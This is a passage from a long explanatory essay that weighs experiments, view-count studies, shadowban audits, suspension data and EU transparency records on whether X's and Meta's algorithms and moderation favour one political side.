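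The Meta and X results are more compatible than they seem. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing so on X had no effect either. If feeds influence people mainly by leading them to new accounts, Meta's participants had already been influenced for years, and three months without the algorithm might not undo much.

But the Meta result is also what one would expect if Facebook's algorithm had never affected anyone's politics. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether provide a hint. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced participants' political polarisation. Quitting before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that effect fell short of the threshold the researchers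 had set in advance. These results fit the earlier explanation, since people who leave also lose the accounts they followed. But they lose everything else on the site as well, including their friends' posts and the advertising.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had changed its algorithm during the study, through temporary measures to reduce misinformation around the election. Participants who kept the algorithmic feed therefore saw an unusual version of it. If those measures removed some of the posts most likely to influence people, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that was less influential than Facebook's normal one.

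The criticism limits what we can learn from the study about Facebook in ordinary times. It doesn't show that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's mind, and it isn't evidence that Meta is politically biased. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could also have altered its ranking during the summer of 2023 without their knowledge.

### Whether engagement explains the skew

None of these experiments shows that anyone at Twitter or X wanted the right to gain. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives the main alternative in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that in this setting it happened to be conservative material. In another country the same system might favour a different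 side. (Whether a skew that nobody intended should count as bias is a separate dispute.)

Good evidence supports the first half of that argument. Posts in the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, shows what sort of posts these tend to be. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each of the two feeds of 806 American Twitter users and asked the users to rate them. The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

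Users rated the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked as less worth seeing than those in their chronological feed, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, there was less anger and partisanship, mostly because users had rejected tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common.

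Ranking angry, partisan posts higher favours one party only if the parties differ in some way that the algorithm responds to. Gauthier and colleagues' data contain one such difference. The percentage changes in this table are calculated from their raw averages.

| Posts from | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% | −56% |
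| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% | −59% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +25% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +31% |

The algorithm cut liberal and conservative news by nearly the same proportion. But people's chronological feeds had contained far more liberal news, so its share of the feed fell by 4.8 percentage points, while conservative news fell by only 1.9. A rule that demoted all news outlets equally, regardless of their politics, would have this result. Activists on both sides gained share, and conservative activists gained somewhat more, so the demotion of news doesn't fully explain the algorithm's effect.

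Efstratiou and colleagues analysed Milli and colleagues' data account by account. They found that, among accounts that used links, pictures or animations, those posting many external links lost the most exposure. They suggest that Twitter may have wanted to keep users on the site. News outlets post links all the time, so a commercial motive would be enough to explain why they did so badly, though a company that disliked the press could have produced the same figures.

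Efstratiou and colleagues also tried to explain the right's advantage. In a sample with 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning users, they used a language model to classify tweets as agitating if they stirred up conflict. Agitating tweets made up 30% of tweets from right-leaning accounts, 22% from left-leaning accounts and 12% from neutral ones. Elon Musk had replied to or retweeted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance, and 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. Both agitating tweets and attention from Musk were associated with greater exposure. After the researchers controlled for these and other characteristics, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones.

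Left-leaning accounts, however, still did worse than neutral ones after the same controls. The accounts' behaviour can therefore explain the right's gain in this study but not the left's loss, so a gap between the two sides remains. That gap could come from partisan treatment, from differences between left-leaning and neutral accounts that the researchers didn't measure, or from the imprecise measure of agitation. The language model measured agitation from a tweet's text alone, and its results agreed only moderately well with one researcher's judgments. Controlling for something measured imprecisely removes only part of its effect.

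The finding about Musk is hard to interpret for a different reason. His attention may have increased an account's exposure, but he may also have replied to accounts because the algorithm was already showing them to everyone, including him. His own tweets were prominent, reaching 94 of the 376 users through the chronological feed and 179 through the algorithmic one. *Platformer* reported that same month that engineers had boosted his posts.

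A third difference between the parties may lie in how their supporters use the reply button. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, examined the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. The researchers used a language model to identify which values each post expressed. They looked only at posts from accounts that participants followed, and examined which of these the algorithm was more likely to put into For You.

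They report how well posts matched people's values as a correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (+0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts did not (−0.15). The mismatch was much worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, Democrats again had a mismatch and Republicans had a very slight match. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society secure, and to demote posts about caring for others.

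The team's explanation is a feedback loop that starts with replies. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts to argue with them. Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values (−0.07), while Republicans' went to posts that slightly agreed with theirs (+0.06). In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. So when a Democrat argues with a post about border security, the network predicts that this person is likely to reply to similar posts. Because replies count so heavily, more of those posts then appear in the person's feed, and the person argues with those too.

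If this is right, the formula and the people who wrote it need not have favoured any party. But the direct evidence is thin. The team analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein calls the study observational and declines to say why Democrats fared worse. X may have had more right-wing posts for Democrats to argue with.

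The university's publicity claimed more than the paper found. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that people engage more with posts that go against their views than with more agreeable ones, but the paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies.

Better support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes his response that the findings were out of date. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said that in July 2026 X made that prediction count 15 times as much for posts by friends, and that this greatly reduced the problem. His account confirms that the loop existed,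 but not that it affected Democrats more or that the change removed any political skew.

Studies of real users differ on whether left-leaning people get a feed at odds with their views. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that, among the accounts 51 far-left participants followed, Twitter amplified tweets from far-left ones by about 22%. It seemed to reduce tweets from right-leaning ones, though that result could be due to chance. The study measured the politics of accounts, not the values in posts, so it doesn't contradict Epstein and colleagues outright. But it suggests that the idea of a single loop pushing left-leaning users towards the right is too simple.

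The right also did better in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't have caused the skew at that time. This may be the strongest reason to take the engagement explanation seriously. His preferences could still have added to the skew later, and the evidence from February 2023 gives some reason to think they did.

### What random assignment can settle

The experiment on X assigned participants to feeds at random, so the groups should not have differed in any other way that mattered. The feed therefore very likely caused the difference in attitudes. The main threat to this conclusion is that people might have dropped out for reasons connected with their politics. Participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave (22.7%, against 20.9% of the others), but the researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the results and concluded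 that dropout didn't explain them.

The experiment tested the whole feed at once. For You added posts from accounts users didn't follow, changed the order of posts, and left out much of the news. Any of these changes, alone or combined, might have shifted opinions. Even the extra conservative posts are only a probable cause, because they weren't randomly assigned.

Milli and colleagues, like Epstein and colleagues, compared two feeds belonging to the same person at the same time. This rules out differences between users about as well as randomly assigning people to feeds, which neither study did. But when researchers go on to ask why some accounts or posts gain more than others, as Efstratiou and colleagues did, they have to compare ones that differ in many ways.

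An experiment that randomly moves a small share of users to a chronological feed also can't show what the platform would be like with no algorithm at all. Everyone else still uses the algorithm and writes posts to suit it. If politicians have learned that angry posts get more reach, those posts will appear in chronological feeds too, and the experiment can't measure how much calmer the politicians might have been without the algorithm.

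To find out whether the weight on replies produces the skew, someone would need to lower that weight for a random group of users and change nothing else. If the right's advantage shrank, that would support the engagement explanation. Outsiders can do something close to this with a browser extension that rearranges posts after X sends them. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used this method in a 2025 study and found that moving posts hostile to the other party up or down changed how people felt about that party. But an extension can only rearrange the posts that X supplies, and changing the weights themselves requires the company's cooperation.

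A platform's cooperation gives researchers many more users to study and better records of what those users saw. Twitter could compare nearly 2 million people on chronological feeds with millions on algorithmic ones and see what appeared on their screens. Gauthier and colleagues had feed recordings from 784 people at the start and 599 at the end, all from desktop computers. For most participants, they had to rely on self-reports of whether people had kept to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. With so few people, they couldn't reliably test whether the effects differed between groups such as Democrats and Republicans.

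But a company that cooperates also decides which experiments take place, what data researchers receive and whether the algorithm changes during the experiments. Michael Wagner, who observed the Meta project as an independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission". A company could refuse permission if it had something to hide and grant it if it expected a flattering result. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem only because X offered a chronological tab. On a platform without one, outsiders would have no second feed to assign people to.

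## Studies of view counts, hidden limits and suspensions

Researchers can gather some evidence about X without the company's permission or volunteers. Since 2022 the site has shown how many views each post has had, and anyone can check whether an account appears in search and whether the company has suspended it. Researchers can collect this information for millions of accounts, but it shows only outcomes, so they have to infer the causes from patterns. A view count, for example, doesn't show who saw a post or in which feed.

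### Musk's posts in July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Elon Musk endorsed Trump on X shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared the response to Musk's posts with the response to other prominent political accounts between 1 January and 25 October, and found a sudden jump in the response to Musk's posts in July.

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, describes their method. They first looked for the date on which engagement shifted, using a technique called CUSUM (cumulative sum). In its simplest form, this means subtracting the average for the whole period from each day's figure and keeping a running total. The total sinks while engagement is below average and climbs once engagement is above it, so the turning point marks the likely date of the shift. For Musk this was 13 July. They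 then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

Subtracting the other accounts' change is supposed to remove the effect of anything that influenced all the accounts, such as growing interest in the election. Musk's posts had already averaged about 4.4 million more views than the others', and the estimated increase after this subtraction was about a further 6.4 million views per post.

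| Change after mid-July | Musk | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

The method works only if Musk's figures and everyone else's would have moved in parallel without a change to the algorithm. The shooting makes that very doubtful. It was major news about one party's candidate, Musk had just endorsed that candidate, and the Republican convention opened two days later. People had more reason to look up Musk that week than to look up Bernie Sanders, whose account was in the comparison. The subtraction removes only the interest that both gained equally, so any extra interest in Musk is counted as part of the "effect". The date can't separate the two explanations either, because a secret boost and a surge of curiosity would both put the turning point on 13 July.

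Retweets rose more than views in both columns of the table, so people who saw a post had apparently become more likely to retweet it. This slightly favours curiosity as the explanation. If X had only shown the same posts to more people, retweets would probably have risen less than views, because most of the extra viewers would have been less interested.

Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. The Republican-leaning accounts had more views from the start and gained about 952,000 more after 14 July, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Unlike the earlier result, this hints at a boost from the ranking, since extra views without extra retweets are roughly what a boost would produce. The same pattern could also appear if many people came to X to read about Trump and didn't repost anything.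 The paper, which Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim to Pinpoint Exact Date* quotes, refers only to a "possible recommendation bias".

Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* fairly criticizes the paper for not mentioning the assassination attempt and for comparing different kinds of accounts. The five Democratic-leaning accounts all belong to politicians, while the Republican-leaning ones belong to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., whose audiences might react quite differently to the same news. X's published code couldn't help settle the matter because the company hadn't updated the public version since July 2023.

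The suspicion had some basis, since *Platformer* had reported that engineers multiplied the score of Musk's posts the year before. View totals can't confirm it, but X could by separating views that came from For You from those that came from the Following feed, searches and visits to Musk's profile. Outsiders could at least check whether attention to Donald Trump Jr.'s posts on Instagram, which Musk doesn't control, jumped on the same day.

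FlowingData's *Users’ engagement declined on X after they argued with Musk* summarises a *New York Times* analysis of three influencers whose daily views dropped after they quarrelled with Elon Musk. The drops are conspicuous, and their timing suggests a link to the quarrels. But readers who like Musk might have chosen to stop engaging with the three influencers. The cases were also picked because views fell, so they can't show how often people quarrel with Musk without losing views.

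### Forty million posts

Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, used view counts on a far larger scale. They took two existing collections of posts, one about military aid to Ukraine from the winter of 2022–23 and one about the 2024 US election, with over 40 million posts between them. Since famous people get more views whatever the algorithm does, the team divided each post's views by its author's followers:

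p-score = views ÷ followers

A post with 500 views by an author with 10,000 followers has a p-score of 0.05. The table gives medians, and the ratios in the last column are calculated from them.

| Comparison | First | Second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: no link / link to a news outlet | 0.246 | 0.033 | 7.5 |
| Election: no link / link to a news outlet | 0.056 | 0.012 | 4.7 |
| Election, ordinary users: pro-Trump / anti-Trump | 0.049 | 0.048 | 1.0 |
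| Election, prominent accounts: pro-Trump / anti-Trump | 0.280 | 0.358 | 0.8 |
| Ukraine: *Kyiv Independent* / RT | 0.084 | 0.007 | 12 |
| Election: Trump / Harris | 0.132 | 0.030 | 4.4 |

Links made the biggest systematic difference, and politics made hardly any. Neither gap between Trump's supporters and his opponents was statistically significant, and the two sides of the argument about Ukraine had similar scores. When posts linked to news outlets, the outlet's political leaning mattered much less than the fact that there was a link. Posts linking to left-wing outlets did somewhat worse than others during the election, but Galeazzi and colleagues found no consistent ordering from left to right.

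This is decent evidence against a crude penalty on one political side, such as one that halved its views without changing its follower counts. It is weaker evidence against a gradual bias, because the baseline is follower counts, which the algorithm also affects. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who switched to the For You feed started following more conservative accounts. If the ranking raises an account's views by 20% and this eventually brings it 20% more followers, its p-score stays the same.

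The result for links may also partly reflect how often accounts post. News outlets and automated accounts post links frequently, and an account that posts 38 times a day, as one in the data did, will probably get few views per follower on each post with or without links. Comparing posts with and without links from the same account would be a better test. Still, Efstratiou and colleagues had found that accounts posting many links lost exposure in Twitter's algorithmic feed, so some penalty is likely.

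The last two rows compare individual accounts. RT is a Russian state broadcaster and the *Kyiv Independent* is a Ukrainian news site. The two had similar numbers of followers, and their readers retweeted at similar rates after seeing a post, so Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that Twitter had probably limited RT. That seems right, but the limit needn't have been a secret decision about RT's opinions, since X openly says it may exclude state-affiliated media from recommendations.

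The gap between Trump and Kamala Harris is harder to interpret. People who saw one of Trump's posts were less likely to retweet it than people who saw one of Harris's (0.25% against 0.43%), and the researchers think it suspicious that the candidate with the less active audience got more views per follower. But both facts could have the same innocent cause if many opponents, curious people and people sent by news stories view Trump's posts and almost never retweet them. He also had fewer posts in the data than Harris, 223 to her 467, so his followers' attention was less divided. An algorithm that favours whatever people reply to could have widened the gap without anyone at X intending it. A deliberate boost could also have widened it, and the p-scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

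### A visibility score from a chatbot

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press and technology companies, reached the opposite conclusion about X. Schneider (2025) wrote in the group's *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* that X was still boosting Democrats in Congress and holding back Republicans nearly three years after Musk bought the company.

"Still" refers to a claim from 2024. As Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* relates, the group had then announced that X's algorithm gave the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer that title and considered Maxine Waters, a Democrat from California, the least toxic member of the House. These rankings came from a "visibility score" for each politician. According to Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance*, another report in the series, the group got the ingredients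 of the score by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Grok rated each account from 0 to 100 on four qualities and also supplied their weights:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| "Mass appeal" (diversity of followers) | 38% |
| Reputation | 30% |
| Toxicity | 21% |
| Retention of followers | 11% |

*X Includes Zero Right-Leaning Media Outlets* (2025), published by Media Research Center a month after the claim about Congress, used the same method. Left-leaning news outlets had an average score of 83 and right-leaning ones 72. The arithmetic is sound, since applying the 2024 weights to Media Research Center's averages for each quality, with toxicity counted in reverse, gives 83.0 and 71.5.

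No part of the arithmetic is a count of views. A chatbot asked for an account's reputation score will produce a plausible number whether or not it can look one up, and the group's procedure suggests that Grok wasn't looking anything up. The researchers asked Grok about the outlets on three different days and averaged the answers, and they averaged five sets of answers to get the weights. If Grok had been reading the weights as constants from a program, they would have been the same each time and wouldn't have needed averaging.

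The report's second half also undermines its findings about X. There the group criticizes Grok for relying on left-wing sources, because Grok cited eight left-leaning outlets and three right-leaning ones when comparing two federal regulators, one appointed by Biden and one by Trump. If Grok does rely on such sources, its low ratings of right-leaning outlets may reflect Grok and its training material, not how X ranks posts. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of right-leaning outlets below what the group considers the threshold for suppression fell from 75% to 29%. The group reads this as a sharp drop in censorship on X, but a newer version of Grok could have produced it just as easily.

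Records of actual views suggest the opposite bias. Reader Supported News' *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear* reproduces a *Washington Post* analysis of 100 congressional accounts from the 2024 campaign, in which Republicans drew far more attention than Democrats. The analysis at least measured real activity on X, but it doesn't prove that X's ranking favours Republicans any more than Grok's scores prove the reverse, because many left-wing users had left the site by then and were no longer viewing posts there. How much each party uses X also affects its total views. Quorum's *2025 Congress on X* (2025), based on 618,545 posts by members of Congress, describes Republicans as having "flipped" the platform in 2024 and widened the gap in 2025. If that means they now post more, their total views would rise under any algorithm.

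A gap in engagement can also arise without an algorithm that ranks posts. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* reports on a study of seven platforms, in which a user's posts linking to the lowest-quality news sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's posts linking to high-quality ones. This held even on Mastodon, where posts appear in chronological order. A party whose supporters share more low-quality news could therefore get slightly more engagement on any platform, although 7% is small compared with the gaps above.

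### Whether shadowbans looked like bugs

View counts reflect every influence on a post's reach, so they are harder to interpret than search results. If someone searches for an account's exact name and the account doesn't appear, the platform has very probably hidden it.

In July 2018 Vice News reported that some senior Republicans were missing from Twitter's automatic search suggestions, and Trump called the practice discriminatory and illegal. Twitter denied shadowbanning anybody, and "certainly" not for their political views, according to ITPro's *Twitter*. The company attributed at least some of the problems to bugs that it had since fixed.

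Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested the bug explanation. In April 2020 their software checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three kinds of limit. A "suggestion ban" keeps an account from being suggested when people search. A "search ban" keeps it out of the results even when people search for its exact name. A "ghost ban" shows other users a notice that the tweet is unavailable. The checks could miss other kinds of limit, but an account that failed a check did have reduced visibility at that moment.

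The researchers started from four sets of accounts. They added the people each account had replied to or retweeted, then repeated this step once for the people they had added. Around accounts chosen at random, 2.34% of users had at least one of the limits, compared with 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of France's National Assembly.

They then asked what a random bug would look like. If it hits each user independently with probability μ, the chance that it hits exactly k people in a circle of n is

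P(k) = C(n, k) × μᵏ × (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With μ at 2.34%, a circle of 703 people should contain about 16 limited accounts. One such circle contained about 319, or 45%. The probability of that under the formula is roughly 1 in 10³¹⁵, and other circles were nearly as lopsided. Overall, 9.3% of a limited user's contacts were limited too, about four times the general rate. A model in which limits spread between contacts like an infection fitted the data much better than the random bug did.

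The limits came in clusters, so the researchers could reject a bug that affects users evenly. But few real bugs do that. A faulty spam detector would limit accounts that behave alike, and those accounts often talk to each other. Twitter would also produce clusters if it correctly caught a ring of spammers, or if it deliberately hid a political movement, since people mostly retweet their own side. Le Merrer and colleagues didn't classify anyone's politics, so their results, including the infection model, can't show which of these caused the clustering.

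(Galeazzi and colleagues looked for something similar in views per follower and found almost nothing. Accounts that interacted with each other had p-scores that were barely correlated, at 0.13 or less. The two results aren't necessarily in conflict, because a limit on a few per cent of users could easily disappear in a measure that varies as wildly as views do.)

### Who had the limits

Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) did look at politics in *Silenced on social media*, repeatedly checking a sample of about 25,000 American Twitter accounts in 2020 and 2021. Jaidka, Churina and colleagues explain in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* that the sample was built from 30 users in each of 1,607 counties, which avoids the usual problem of studying only people who complain. Besides the three limits above, the team checked for "reply downtiering", which hides an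 account's replies behind a "Show more replies" button.

Shadowbans were fairly rare. In an earlier version of the work, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021) reported that 6.2% of accounts had at least one limit at some point in the study. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to have one, and verified or older accounts were less likely.

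Twitter was more likely to push down replies from users who wrote offensively or about politics, whether the political topics were left-wing or right-wing. These effects changed over time. Hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride were associated with limits in 2020 but not in 2021. The 2020 result does not fit the view that Twitter under its previous management hid only conservatives. The 2021 version found little sign that right-wing accounts were more likely to be shadowbanned, after controls for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of an account's network.

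Those controls make sense if Twitter's measures of spam and abuse were fair. If its software had misclassified enthusiastic Trump supporters as bots, and the researchers' bot detector made the same error, the controls would hide the bias. The finding about incivility is also weaker than it sounds. The 2021 text lists incivility among the predictors of a shadowban, but according to the accompanying table, uncivil accounts were less likely to have a search ban or a ghost ban.

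When these audits were done, in 2020 and 2021, a verified account usually belonged to someone Twitter considered notable. Now anyone can pay for the badge, so the finding about verified users may no longer hold. The company once denied limiting visibility but now acknowledges it. Galeazzi and colleagues point out that its 2024 terms of service mention such limits, and some users can now download a report of the labels on their own accounts. But outsiders have found it harder to check other people's accounts since X restricted academic access to its data in June 2023. Jaidka and colleagues had another audit under way in April 2025. Until someone publishes a newer audit, the evidence comes from before the company's owners, rules and algorithm changed.

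### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Suspensions are the easiest penalty to observe, because the account stops working and its page shows a suspension notice. People have also used suspensions to make a simple argument that platforms are biased against conservatives because they suspend more conservatives. Reason magazine links that argument to J.D. Vance, then a vice-presidential candidate.

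Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the time of the 2020 presidential election for *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, which *Nature* published in October 2024. Accounts that had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption and Content Moderation*.

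Mosleh and colleagues then looked at what the accounts had posted before Twitter acted. They scored the links using quality ratings of 60 news domains and found a gap of about the same size. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where some of the team worked, the pro-Trump accounts shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

Left-leaning bias among fact-checkers can't explain this gap, because it remained when groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rated the sites, and even when the team counted only the Republicans' ratings.

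Finally, the researchers simulated suspension rules that took no account of politics. The rules still affected the pro-Trump side more, as an evenly enforced rule will when one group breaks it more often.

In MIT Sloan's account of the research, co-author David Rand concludes that even a completely neutral policy against low-quality information would sanction conservatives more and might look biased.

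The simulation shows that a neutral policy could have produced a gap in suspensions like the real one, but it doesn't show that Twitter's policy was neutral, because a prejudiced policy could have produced the same gap. If the moderators had let Biden supporters off for things they punished in Trump supporters, the ratio might have been 4.4 where a fair policy would have given 3, and nobody could tell from the 4.4 alone. The gaps in links and suspensions are both around fourfold, but this similarity is weak evidence of neutrality, because suspensions needn't rise in proportion to links. A rule that suspended only the heaviest sharers could turn a fourfold gap in links into a much larger gap in suspensions.

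We also don't know whether links were the reason for the suspensions. Twitter also suspends accounts for spam, threats and evading earlier bans. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, it removed tens of thousands of accounts for spreading the QAnon conspiracy theory, which would have affected almost only Trump's supporters. To apply the equal-penalty test, researchers would need Twitter's stated reason for each suspension, which the public records don't contain.

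### Since the rules loosened

X and Meta have since relaxed their rules on misinformation. X relies heavily on Community Notes, a system in which volunteers propose corrections to posts. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so neither party's supporters should be able to get one published alone.

The notes are a useful check on the earlier work because they involve no fact-checkers or hired raters. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the system had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They found no meaningful surplus of Republicans on X that could explain the difference.

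The researchers call this strong evidence of a real difference in behaviour. It does make it harder to argue that the judges are biased, but some doubt remains. The comparison is based on numbers of posts, while the check for a surplus is based on numbers of users. If Republicans on X post more often than Democrats, or reach more people, volunteers will find more of their posts to correct even if the same fraction of each party's posts is misleading. Volunteers also choose which posts to work on, and the rule about agreement applies only after someone has proposed a note.

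A note isn't a suspension, either, so these figures don't show which side X now penalises more. But the change in the rules makes it possible to test Mosleh and colleagues' explanation for the 2020 gap in suspensions. If misinformation rules caused most of that gap, it should have narrowed once X enforced fewer of them. Someone could repeat the original count with accounts that posted campaign hashtags in 2024 and see whether the ratio is still near 4.4.

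## Transparency reports, notices to users and access for researchers

Twitter did not publish its reason for each of the many account suspensions it made after the 2020 election, so outsiders had to guess. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires the largest platforms to explain each restriction to the user, send a copy to a public database, publish total numbers of restrictions, and open some of their data to researchers. American law requires far less, and the First Amendment limits how much more it could require.

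### What the totals leave out

A transparency report totals a company's moderation decisions over some period. Google began publishing figures on government requests around 2010 and Twitter followed in 2012, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study of the DSA's database. The DSA makes reports on moderation compulsory, and since the second half of 2025 the largest platforms have had to use a common template. These platforms report how many posts they restricted and under which rule, how users' appeals turned out, how often software made the decision, and how accurate that software is.

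Suppose, using invented numbers, that in six months users write 15,000 posts that break a rule against hate speech, 10,000 of them left-wing and 5,000 right-wing. Two platforms could treat these posts quite differently and still publish the same transparency report. The example would work equally well with the two sides swapped.

| | Fair platform | Biased platform |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing posts removed, out of 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 3,000 (30%) |
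| Right-wing posts removed, out of 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| **Published:** posts removed | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| **Published:** share of removed posts that broke the rule | 100% | 100% |
| **Published:** share of rule-breaking posts removed | 40% | 40% |

The second platform enforces its rule twice as strictly against the right as against the left, but its published figures match the fair platform's exactly. Appeals wouldn't expose the bias either, because everyone whose post it removed had broken the rule, and nobody files an appeal over a stranger's post that stayed up.

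Adding the politics of each removed post would make matters worse. The biased platform would report 3,000 removals from each side and look even-handed, while the fair one would report twice as many from the left. An auditor also needs the rule-breaking posts that the platform left alone, and platforms don't list those, partly because they haven't found them all. (European privacy law also treats political opinions as especially sensitive, so a company has good reason not to keep a file of its users' politics.)

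*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports from eight social media platforms to use the new template. Facebook's figures imply that 96% of what its software flagged broke the rules, but that the software caught only 52% of what it should have. They don't show whose posts it missed. YouTube put the share caught at 0.15% for users' content and nearly 100% for advertisements, a gap so wide that it's unclear what the company was measuring.

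### A reason for each restriction

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts a post or account it considers illegal or against its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the platform relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. It must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms decide how much detail to give.

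The duty covers demotion as well as removal, and the law's preamble mentions shadow banning. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied the duty to X, which had limited the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after the Dutch researcher shared criticism of an EU proposal on detecting child abuse material. Someone in his position could easily suspect political censorship. X said its software had wrongly linked the post to child abuse, and the court held that X should have given him a proper statement of reasons.

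An individual user can learn from a notice which rule the platform applied, and sometimes that the platform made a mistake. The notice is much weaker evidence about bias, because a moderator who removed a post for its politics would presumably cite a rule about something else.

Ordinary ranking doesn't trigger a notice, because the platform hasn't found that anyone broke a rule. A company that secretly multiplied the ranking scores of one party's posts by 0.8 might use the same reason to argue that it owed nobody a notice.

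Notices would be more useful to researchers in bulk. If thousands of volunteers shared all their posts and any notices they had received, researchers would have the restricted posts, the unrestricted ones and the platform's stated reasons, which is most of what the equal-penalty test requires. People who feel wronged would probably be more eager to volunteer, so researchers would have to recruit participants without mentioning censorship.

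### The public database

Article 24 requires platforms to send every statement of reasons to a database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Trujillo and colleagues downloaded 630 million statements from the eight platforms for the second half of 2025 alone.

Each statement has up to 35 fields. The platform picks the main category from a list of 17, which includes negative effects on civic discourse or elections. No field contains the post or records its politics. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests how well different kinds of record document a decision, notes that the database must exclude personal data. So an auditor can count the restrictions in each category, but can't sort them by party or check whether the platform applied its rule correctly.

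Many of the categories are vague as well. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. In the last 100 days of that period, platforms chose the catch-all category "scope of platform service" in 41% of cases on average, compared with 43% in the database's first 100 days. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. Ranucci and colleagues think the list of categories is partly to blame. A post that breaks a rule against violence also breaks the platform's terms, so the vaguer label is still accurate.

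Demotions are especially hard to find. In the sample that *Automated Transparency* covers, from the database's first months, platforms labelled just 0.08% of visibility restrictions as demotions, nearly all of them on Facebook. But they put another 8% under "other", and the explanations there were almost all of the type "Limited distribution" or "not eligible for recommendation in the For You feed". Most users would call those demotions. Counting them raises the share to about 8%, roughly a hundred times the official figure. (The sample also included shopping sites, which mostly disable product listings, so the share for social media alone was probably higher still.)

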